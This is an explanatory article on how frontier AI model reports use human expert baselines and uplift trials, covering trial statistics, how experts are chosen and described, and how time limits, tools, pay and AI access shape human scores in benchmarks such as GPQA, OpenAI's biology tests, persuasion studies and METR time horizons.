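# Reporting human expert baselines and uplift trial results in frontier model reports

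## Why model reports compare AI models with people

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually also publishes a document that gives test results and the company's judgment of the model's safety. Most developers call this document a model card or a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, uses the term "model report" for all such documents. A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has chapters on training data, OpenAI's own use of the model, safeguards, and the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The chapters on abilities rest largely on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm.

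Model reports measure people's performance in two ways. A human baseline is people's measured performance on the same test as the model, which the developer uses to interpret the model's score. The people who take the test are called baseliners. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people working with an AI model to people working without it. The trial measures what the people accomplish and does not score the model directly. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of such studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They call "uplift" a misnomer because access to AI does not always improve people's performance.

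### Reading a score and reading a trial

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 44% on a 50-question test of laboratory troubleshooting. That score is nearly useless without context. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, guessing alone would score about 25%. If they are open questions, the model has beaten the specialists if working virologists average 30%, but is far below them if they average 90%. Even a reported expert score of 30% needs explanation, because those experts may have been doctoral students answering outside their own field, with ten minutes a question and no internet. Their score would then be a poor guide to what a specialist can do on an ordinary working day. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have placed a model "above human average" in their reports without defining whose average they mean, and that others give no human comparison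 even where one would plainly matter.

Now suppose the same developer runs a trial in a teaching laboratory, where people with a science degree but no laboratory experience have two weeks to grow a harmless bacterium. The developer reports that participants with the model did twice as well as those without it. That would be correct if 8 of 40 people succeeded with the model and 4 of 40 without it, or if 32 of 40 succeeded with it and 16 of 40 without it. A safety team would react very differently to a trial in which four-fifths of the people with the model failed than to one in which four-fifths succeeded.

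The vocabulary for telling them apart comes mostly from medical research. The first term is randomization, which means that researchers assign participants to groups by chance. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated ones might choose the group with the model, and the model would seem to have caused their success. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomized trials.

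In an uplift trial, the control arm works without the model and the treatment arm works with it. The measured effect depends on what resources the control arm has. If the control arm has a search engine and textbooks, more of its members will succeed, so the same model will appear to help less.

The risk ratio is the success rate in the treatment arm divided by the success rate in the control arm. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome was often death or illness. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the arms. Both versions of the invented trial have a ratio of 2 although their success rates differ, so readers also need the two rates.

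A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed so that, over many repetitions of the study, a stated share of such ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. For 8 successes with the model against 4 without it, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.65 to about 6, so the data are consistent with the model making people somewhat less likely to succeed or making them six times as likely. For 32 against 16, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3. That range is entirely above 1, so the data give some evidence that the model helps.

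Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 40 people in each arm has only about a one in four chance of detecting the change. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 people in each arm. A small trial that finds no significant effect therefore provides only weak reassurance. Many trials are small. The studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and a trial of the median size would miss that doubling more than half the time. Researchers can use fewer participants if they measure performance on a finer scale than success or failure.

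### Thresholds in human terms

Testing people is good scientific practice, but it also helps developers apply their own safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish such a framework, a policy that ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. The companies word many of these thresholds as statements about people.

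OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach Critical is to be able to "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". For AI research, High means an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". These definitions may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company considers the framework a poor fit for the systems it now builds. But OpenAI was still using the levels in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination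 that both of its new models meet High for biology and chemistry, and that the larger one, Astra, is the first model it has released externally at High for AI self-improvement.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also bases its thresholds on levels of human expertise. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The upper one concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop novel weapons. Under the policy, such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. One way for a model to cross the AI research threshold is to be able to replace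 all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also used to have a lower AI research threshold, for fully automating entry-level research work. Its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026), dates that threshold to March 2025, before the company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

Each of these sentences describes a comparison that somebody could in principle make. A claim about novices calls for an uplift trial with novices, and a claim that a model can stand in for a specialist calls for specialists, at least as baseliners. The frameworks also specify part of the control arm. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and help to its own researchers against their 2024 baseline. Anthropic compares the well-funded team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. These past baselines are awkward for anyone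 running a trial now. Paskov and colleagues point out that AI tools have become so common in everyday work that researchers struggle to define a proper control condition. A control arm with today's internet would probably give a different estimate of the same model's effect than one with the 2021 internet, the baseline in OpenAI's threshold for novices.

The thresholds for weapons also depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". Neither company attaches a number to these words, so even after a large and careful trial, the developer must still decide whether an increase of, say, 10 percentage points is enough. OpenAI has acknowledged this for at least one test, a simulated laboratory test by an outside group, Sequitur Research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it does not yet have an "indicative threshold" of concerning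 uplift for that test.

### From benchmarks to trials

For some years developers could mostly avoid such judgments because their models did badly enough on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a developer can run quickly and in the same way on every new model. As long as models scored below human experts on biology benchmarks, a human baseline supported a simple argument for safety: a model that knows less than a virologist about why an experiment failed cannot do the virologist's job. The argument was never conclusive, because a model can be worse than a virologist and still be far more useful to a beginner than a search engine. Low scores were inexpensive to obtain and did provide some evidence of safety, but they were stronger evidence against expert-level ability than against help to novices.

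When a model scored below human experts, the result gave some grounds for ruling out a danger, but this argument stopped working in early 2025. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to an essay for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The essay adds that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks and that these tests are no longer enough to assess the risk. A score above the experts' does not establish the danger, because answering written questions about laboratory work is different from getting a beginner through the work itself. The beginner has to notice what went wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand.

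OpenAI's decisions in 2025 show how much this left to the company's judgment. OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach High in any category, despite its result against the virologists. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told reporters that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) described the concern using OpenAI's term, "novice uplift". OpenAI later published the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, a product that could act on a user's behalf. Benchmarks could no longer establish that the model was safe, but OpenAI also stated that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, which it called a precaution.

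An uplift trial directly tests whether AI helps novices, which is why trials became more important once benchmarks were less useful as evidence. The two methods can also give different results. In a mid-2025 trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices did laboratory tasks with or without AI. The AI had no significant effect on success across the core tasks combined, which surprised many experts.

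Trials have not replaced benchmarks in model reports, mainly because of time. A developer typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models appeared during the Active Site study alone. Money is less of an obstacle. The METR essay, whose author helped run that study, puts its cost at $1.9 million, against $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, and names skilled staff as the main bottleneck. The essay proposes continuing to run benchmarks on each model and adding large trials about twice a year to check them. OpenAI had already outlined a similar arrangement in its framework, with fast evaluations that keep pace with releases and "periodic deeper dives" to validate them. The essay accepts that this approach suits only releases a company can partly undo. If a developer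 has already published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), a worrying trial result six months later comes too late.

Something similar has happened in assessing AI research ability, but with no trial to use instead. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than the company would like.

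OpenAI already treats its newest models as High in biology, so the open question is whether they reach Critical, and the GPT-6.2 card has a separate group of evaluations for that threshold. Critical concerns experts and novel threats, where trials are hardest to run. The METR essay lists the reasons: expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of a pilot exercise smaller than a trial, in which two leading pandemic scientists used a version of Astra without its usual safeguards and tried, with simple and open-ended prompts, to get ideas for new biological threats from it. They found the model weak at this. Their opinion is well informed, but they were judging the model, so the exercise produced no baseline score and had no control arm.

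## Who the human experts were

Developers variously use "expert" to mean someone with a degree, training in the exact subject of the test, years of practice, hands-on experience, or good past results on similar tasks. Leading pandemic scientists count as experts under almost any definition, but the people behind most human baselines are harder to classify. The score a model has to beat therefore depends on which definition the developer chose.

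A degree is the easiest of these to check, but readers learn the least from it. Experts described as "PhD-level" may not have a PhD. *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI paper introducing a science benchmark, counts doctoral candidates among its "PhD scientists", alongside postdocs and professors. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "PhD-level virologists" who wrote one set of questions also include PhD candidates. Both groups wrote questions rather than setting a baseline, but developers describe baseliners in the same terms.

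Expert scores depend heavily on whether the questions are in the experts' own fields. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 25 each in virology, bacteriology, protein chemistry and toxicology, and a typical specialist gets 60% right in their own field and 35% right elsewhere. If every specialist answers all 100 questions, they average about 41%. If each answers only the 25 in their own field, they average 60%. A model that scores 50% would beat the experts under the first design and lose to them under the second, even though the experts are the same. Both designs are valid because they answer different questions. The all-questions average compares the model with one scientist working alone, and the own-field average compares it with a team that has the right specialist for every question. OpenAI's o3 outperformed virologists in 2025 on questions in their own specialties, which makes the result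 more impressive than the percentage alone suggests.

People with many years in a field can also lack recent hands-on experience. One of OpenAI's biology tests includes troubleshooting questions meant to be obscure to anyone who has never tried the procedure. A technician with no doctorate may well answer such questions better than a professor who has not done lab work in decades. Choosing experts by past results avoids this problem because it excludes people who have the credential but are not good at the task. It also tends to produce the highest baseline.

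McCaslin and colleagues want model reports to disclose anything about how the developer recruited its experts that could bias the sample, such as drawing them all from one research group. Members of one group have learned the same methods from the same supervisors, so they tend to know and miss the same things, and fifteen of them provide less evidence than fifteen experts with no connection to one another. Recruiting by referral can cause a milder version of this problem.

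Ties to the developer are a further concern because the developer may be tempted to favor experts who produce the result it wants. Weak experts make the model look impressive in a launch announcement, while strong experts make it look harmless in a safety assessment because it scores below them. Exclusions can also push the baseline either way. Dropping people who made no effort is reasonable but raises the human score, so readers need to know the exclusion rule and whether the developer set it before seeing the results. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published baselines and found that they often omit such details.

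### GPQA and the "PhD-level" model

Much of the talk of "PhD-level" AI goes back to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Experts in those fields wrote the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

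GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39%. This was higher than the score of highly skilled people given a search engine and half an hour, but 26 points below the experts' score, and either comparison could have been used in a press release.

The specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. A model scoring 70% would therefore be above the specialists if the report used the 65% figure, but below them if it used 74%.

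Most developers now use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions chosen because both of the experts who checked each one answered it correctly and most people from outside the field got it wrong. Since those experts' correct answers determined which questions were included, a fair baseline for Diamond has to come from different people.

OpenAI recruited new experts for its model o1 in September 2024. Its post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) opens with the claim that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. It explains that OpenAI had experts with PhDs answer the Diamond questions, but does not give their number or fields. A news report that Human Progress reposted as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives scores of just under 70% for the experts and 78% for o1.

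The missing information about the experts' fields matters here because o1's scores varied so much by subject. On single attempts it got 93% of the physics questions right, but only 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. The pooled expert score was just under 70%, so o1's whole lead comes from physics. Readers can't tell whether the chemists OpenAI recruited beat o1 in their own subject, which they would have done by scoring around 70%. They also can't tell whether many of the recruits were biologists struggling with physics questions, in which case the pooled score understates how well a physicist would have done.

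OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. The news report said that o1 beat "PhD-level scholars". *FrontierScience* later gave the GPQA expert baseline as 70%, citing Rein and colleagues, whose specialists scored 65%. The 70% figure is closer to what OpenAI's own recruits scored. The same paper reports 92% for GPT-5.2, which is higher than all of these human scores, so the model outscores the experts on GPQA whichever baseline is used, though GPQA covers only four-option questions in three sciences.

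### The scientists behind OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI reports how many people it tested for two of its biology tests. One is an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions to require written answers. The other is TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about 52 protocols that are not available online. Scientists wrote down procedures they had personally used, then made up realistic mistakes. A third test covers tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up at the bench and rarely publish. It has 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific.

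The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about the human experts in its system cards of July 2025, April 2026 and September 2026, alongside the scores of GPT-6 Astra, the September model. Astra refused to answer many questions, so OpenAI also gives a cautious score that counts each refusal as a success.

| Test | People tested | Stated qualifications | Human scores | GPT-6 Astra: raw, then with refusals counted as successes |
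|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 | PhD, more than one year of wet-lab experience | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) | 41%, 45% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | PhD, "independent" | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48%, 63% |
| Tacit knowledge | not stated | PhD | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | 63%, 90% |

The 54% for ProtocolQA was described as a "consensus" score in July 2025 and still was in the April 2026 card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, but in September it was described as the 80th percentile.

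The stated qualifications are broad enough to include both a plant geneticist and a virologist. A PhD in experimental biology normally involves several years in a laboratory, so the one-year minimum mainly excludes people who work at a computer. OpenAI does not report the fields of the 19 scientists or the 12, how it found them, whether any had worked for the company before, whether it excluded anyone, or whether each person answered every question. "Independent" could mean independent of OpenAI, of the question writers, or of one another.

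These gaps make the TroubleshootingBench result hard to use. The question writers came from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering. If the 12 people tested were mostly protein engineers, 36.4% is weak evidence of how a virologist would do on the virology protocols, and Astra's 48% is less remarkable than it looks. Astra's lead is striking if each of them answered within their own specialty. The group is also very small. The 80th percentile of 12 scores lies between the third- and fourth-best, so replacing one or two strong scientists could shift the figure noticeably.

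On ProtocolQA, whether a model scores above or below the experts can depend on who counts as an expert. Astra's score is 45% when refusals count as successes. This is higher than the 42% scored by the typical scientist with a PhD and a year of lab experience, but lower than the 54% or more scored by the top fifth of those scientists, who are a fair standard if an expert is someone who has proved good at this kind of question. OpenAI uses 54% as its indicative threshold and so reports Astra as below it.

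Both definitions are defensible, but they suit different worries. The test informs OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns help to novices. A beginner would gain a good deal from a tutor of ordinary competence, which favors using the 42%. The 54% fits better if the worry is that a model could replace an unusually good troubleshooter. Astra leads the typical scientist by only three points, or three to four of the 108 questions, and the lead disappears on the raw score.

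### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested several kinds of expert. The team works at universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, not for a developer. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the effect of each group of persuaders with that of a control conversation, in which participants chatted with an AI about something neutral.

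| Persuaders | People | How they qualified | Average shift, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | UK-representative sample of paid online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Canvassers for a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semifinal or better at a major international competition | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
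| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Returning debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

The AI models beat every group, by 8.2 points for the random laypeople and by about 4 for the coached debaters.

The selected laypeople are the clearest example of experts chosen by their results. Before the main study, 1,154 online workers competed in four rounds over three weeks, on the same task and platform, and the researchers invited back roughly the top tenth. Those people did about as well as the canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A report that compared a model only with "professional persuaders" would sound much stronger than one that compared it only with "members of the public", even though the two baselines are nearly the same here.

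The 56 debaters included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions, and the others had reached at least a semifinal. They averaged 8.9 years of competition. They voted on which policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other groups then had to argue the same ones. Their record and their choice of positions make them a demanding baseline for arguing about policy in writing. They are a less informative baseline for persuasion in general, since debaters train to win over judges, usually out loud.

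In the fourth experiment, the canvassers did a task closer to their own work. Eighteen of them, from the firm AppcoUK, tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for that charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This supports the fairly specific claim that AI beats working fundraisers at raising small sums by text for a cause their firm knows well. Much of the canvassers' experience was presumably face to face, and the experiment does not show who would raise more in person. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than anyone they tested, as might people the audience already knows and trusts.

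Group averages could still hide a few people who are more persuasive than the AI. The researchers therefore estimated an effect for each of the 318 persuaders in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's. The highest, from a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI's. Their method pulls each person's estimate toward the group's average, which might hide an exceptional persuader, so they repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three estimates were then significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The finding that AI was more persuasive thus holds under every definition of an expert that the team tried, whereas Astra's position on ProtocolQA depends on the definition used.

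### How much a report can say about its experts

Biologists are harder to describe in public than debaters. Few people have handled the most dangerous pathogens, so if a report gave a baseliner's specialty, employer and career length, any colleague could identify that person, and perhaps so could someone who wants to misuse their knowledge. A list of narrow specialties might also reveal which steps of making a weapon the test covers.

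Because of such risks, McCaslin and colleagues recommend describing the experts as a group rather than individually. They offer a model paragraph about 15 invented experts. It lists the number in each of four fields, the range and average of their years of experience, how many had published on modifying pathogens, and how many had worked in high-containment laboratories. It also includes how the developer found them and the fact that 13 of the 15 were based in the United States. The paragraph never links one attribute to another, so nobody can use it to assemble a profile of an individual expert. If even totals would reveal too much, they suggest that the developer show the details to an outside body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

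Even totals can come close to identifying someone who is the group's only specialist in a rare virus, so the developer would have to count that person under a broader category such as virology. Readers would lose little, and OpenAI has already published more revealing descriptions. In its card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI disclosed that two virologists who probed the model worked for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and had 6 and 10 years of hands-on experience with highly pathogenic human viruses. OpenAI has also named the four disciplines of the people who wrote TroubleshootingBench, which reveals more about the test's content than the fields of the people who took it. If the 12 baseliners came from the same four disciplines, OpenAI could say so without revealing anything sensitive.

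## Time limits, tools and payment given to the people tested

Experts' scores on a test depend on the time, tools and payment they are given. Twelve scientists who average 36% in an hour without the internet might average 50% with a whole afternoon, a search engine and a bonus for right answers. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a model. People need it too, but they may get much less. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that METR put two to three engineer-weeks into the set-up for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The people who took *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, got seven bullet points of instructions before they saw the tasks.

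When people perform below their ability, the model looks better by comparison. Readers can judge how much this affected the results only if the report describes how the developer elicited human performance, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

### What moves a human score

Extra time raises scores until people run out of ideas or patience. The limit alone can mislead, because people often stop early. If a developer allows five hours and most people submit after forty minutes, the result is a forty-minute baseline. A report should therefore give the limit, the time people used, and how the developer measured that time. *ABC-Bench* capped each challenge at five hours and asked people to report their own time, promising that the answer would not affect their pay. The promise removes one reason to lie, but a recording is more reliable than memory. A report should also make clear whether the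 limit was strict. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which people and models build AI agents for a simulated business user, had a "soft" limit of four hours.

Access to the internet and familiar software also raises scores, especially on questions already answered online. A closed-book test can still be a sensible measure of knowledge. A report should list which tools people could use and whether the model had the same ones. If a model with web search beats a biologist without it, web search may account for the entire lead.

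An unfamiliar interface can lower people's scores until they get used to it. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 AI models did AI research by sending written descriptions of experiments to the same coding agent. An automated monitor rejected any description that was too vague or too specific about the code. It rejected 5.6 descriptions per run from the best expert on each task, compared with about 0.5 from Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human descriptions left out necessary details. The experts learned quickly, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejections used no computing time, so they probably did the experts little harm here. On a short timed test, learning the interface could have taken much of the time. A report should say how much practice people had before the test began.

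Pay affects effort, so reports should state the amount, what people had to do to earn it, and any bonus. A flat fee per task rewards finishing quickly, while an hourly wage gives no financial reason to hurry. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to check their work and persist when a task becomes tedious, so it should raise scores most on long tasks. *ABC-Bench* paid people on completion of each challenge and reviewed their work along the way, which discourages careless answers but may not reward excellent ones.

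### When the time limit changes the winner

Suppose an AI agent scores 60 points on a research task within an hour and then barely improves. A human expert spends most of the first two hours reading and has 20 points by then, but reaches 60 after six hours and 80 after sixteen. A developer that stops both at two hours can report that its model scored three times as high as the expert. With a sixteen-hour limit, the same expert would beat the same agent by almost 20 points.

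The time limit given to human baseliners can affect the score a model needs to pass. RE-Bench, a benchmark that METR released in 2024, has seven machine-learning research tasks, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. Its baseliners were told to get the best score they could. When Kwa and colleagues reused these tasks, they counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of the people who had spent seven to nine hours. With a two-hour limit, people would presumably have scored lower, and some models that failed would have passed.

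AI agents have since beaten experts over much longer periods. In *TasteVal*, each participant had 40 hours of computing time on one high-end GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models) and a 120-hour time limit. The median participant worked for 67 hours. The experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its final results were also about 14% better, on a scale from a deliberately weak solution to the best expert's.

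Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated the results under shorter limits by ignoring everything that people and models did after a given point. At every limit from 10 to 40 hours of computing time, Opus 5.5 was 2.0 to 2.4 times as efficient as the experts. They found no clear evidence that the experts would overtake the models with a longer limit. These checks make the result much more convincing than a lead at a single time limit.

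The tasks did suit AI in one respect, because everyone could get a quick and reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They did not test people without scores, so nobody knows whether experts would have lost as much. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest tests of abilities relevant to AI research. These include tasks that call for more judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.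 So agents now beat strong experts at multi-day research with a clear measure of success, but not at everything researchers do.

### METR's estimates of human time

METR's best-known work uses the time people take as its human baseline, rather than a score. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model would have a 50% chance of succeeding, which it calls the model's time horizon. Anything that slows people down makes the model look more capable. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the model's time horizon will be too.

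Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made roughly 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks, and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants. METR kept the 286 attempts that succeeded and had no other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. For each task, it then took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to unusually long times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements, describes the same basic method, with people generally getting the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

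A bonus for speed directly shortens the human time, and the choice of average and the exclusion of failures also lower the estimate. Suppose one person finishes a task in one hour, another takes four, and a third gives up after six. METR's method gives two hours. The ordinary average of the two successes is 2.5 hours, and counting the third person would raise the estimate further, since six hours was not enough for them. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limitations of time horizons that it had left out failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It estimated that using ordinary averages would increase the times by about 25%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking the failures into account would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

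Baseliners' lack of context has the opposite effect. An employee who maintains a piece of software knows its history and can often guess where a bug is. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors on five real problems in METR's own code, they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR designs its usual tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap should be smaller on those, but it still thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor. In its January note, METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster than its baseliners.

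Weak motivation can distort the comparison even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a different kind of horizon, the task length at which a model becomes no more reliable than people. People fail more often on long tasks, and on this measure their failures count in the model's favor. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. One objection in the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is that METR's baseliners were not very well incentivized. One participant conceded in reply that if motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. The example is extreme because the method extrapolates far beyond the data, but it is a good reason to report what people earned and how often they gave up.

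When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its method in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 had estimated times. Such estimates can be too long or too short. For 96 tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours, about a quarter more than the 1.37 hours people took. Kwa and colleagues found that the easiest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, took their contractors longer than estimated. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. According to Newsroom America, the November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Timing people on such tasks is expensive, so estimates will probably remain important.

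These problems affect the horizon of a particular model much more than the trend across models. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The available data could not rule out that METR had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, which could also bias the trend. A developer that cites a time horizon in a model report is using the less reliable number, because the report is about one model.

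### People with AI and people without it

AI access usually raises human scores, and by more as models improve, so a report that says baseliners could use AI should name the model. Policies on AI use vary widely between benchmarks, as the table shows. The RE-Bench entry on AI use comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about another benchmark.

| Benchmark | Time limit for people | AI they could use |
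|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | About 8 hours | AI assistance allowed |
| *ABC-Bench* | 5 hours per challenge | None, unless told otherwise |
| *TasteVal* | 40 hours of GPU time within 120 hours | Claude Opus 4.8 for coding, but no AI for designing experiments or interpreting results |
| *AppSci-Bench* | 4 hours, as a soft limit | Claude Code, a coding assistant, with Opus 4.8 |

Comparing models with people who work without AI is still useful for tracking progress over the years, even though AI is now part of everyday work, because unaided people's scores change much more slowly than models' scores. If the people tested always had the newest AI, their scores would rise with every release, and a model could improve greatly without ever outscoring them.

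A person with the previous model is usually the better comparison when a company is deciding whether to release a new one. People already have the previous model, including those who might misuse it, so the decision depends on what the new model would add. METR piloted this approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly giving people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asking them to make a program for training AI models run faster. Each person had eight hours of active work. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached after eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

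Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total improvement. If each of three successive models made people 1.8 times as fast as the one before, the third would make them almost six times as fast as they were at the start, but none of the three reports would contain that figure. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as people working without AI or with a named older model.

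*AppSci-Bench* gave people the same model they were competing against, which tests whether a person still adds anything to what the model can do alone. Two people attempted each task, and the AI agent did worse than the better of them on most tasks. This is weak evidence that people still add something, because the agent's score was its average over three successful attempts, and the better of two people has an advantage over an average. Overall, neither side was consistently ahead.

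*TasteVal* isolates experiment design by giving everyone the same AI coder. Its result shows that Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than experts who cannot discuss their ideas with an AI. Many researchers now do discuss ideas with an AI, and the result does not show whether Opus 5.5 would beat them.

A ban on AI use is hard to enforce. *ABC-Bench* told people not to use AI, asked them afterwards whether they had, and required those hired through the freelancing site Upwork to use a time tracker that captured their screens. METR recorded screens and audio for HCAST and reviewed the recordings. These measures should catch someone who opens a chatbot on their work computer, but a screen recording can't show AI use on a phone. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so even someone trying to follow the rule may get some help from AI if they have internet access.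 Undetected AI use inflates the human baseline, which makes the model look weaker by comparison. In an uplift trial, undetected AI use in the control arm hides the model's effect. Developers should report what the rule was, how they checked compliance and how many attempts they threw out.

### Equal conditions and best conditions

Most of these studies try to give people and models the same time, tools and instructions. This supports a claim about who does better within those limits, but rarely about who would do the job better in practice, because people and models need different things. A person may need a week, a colleague to talk to and their own software, while a model may do best with specially written tools and hundreds of attempts.

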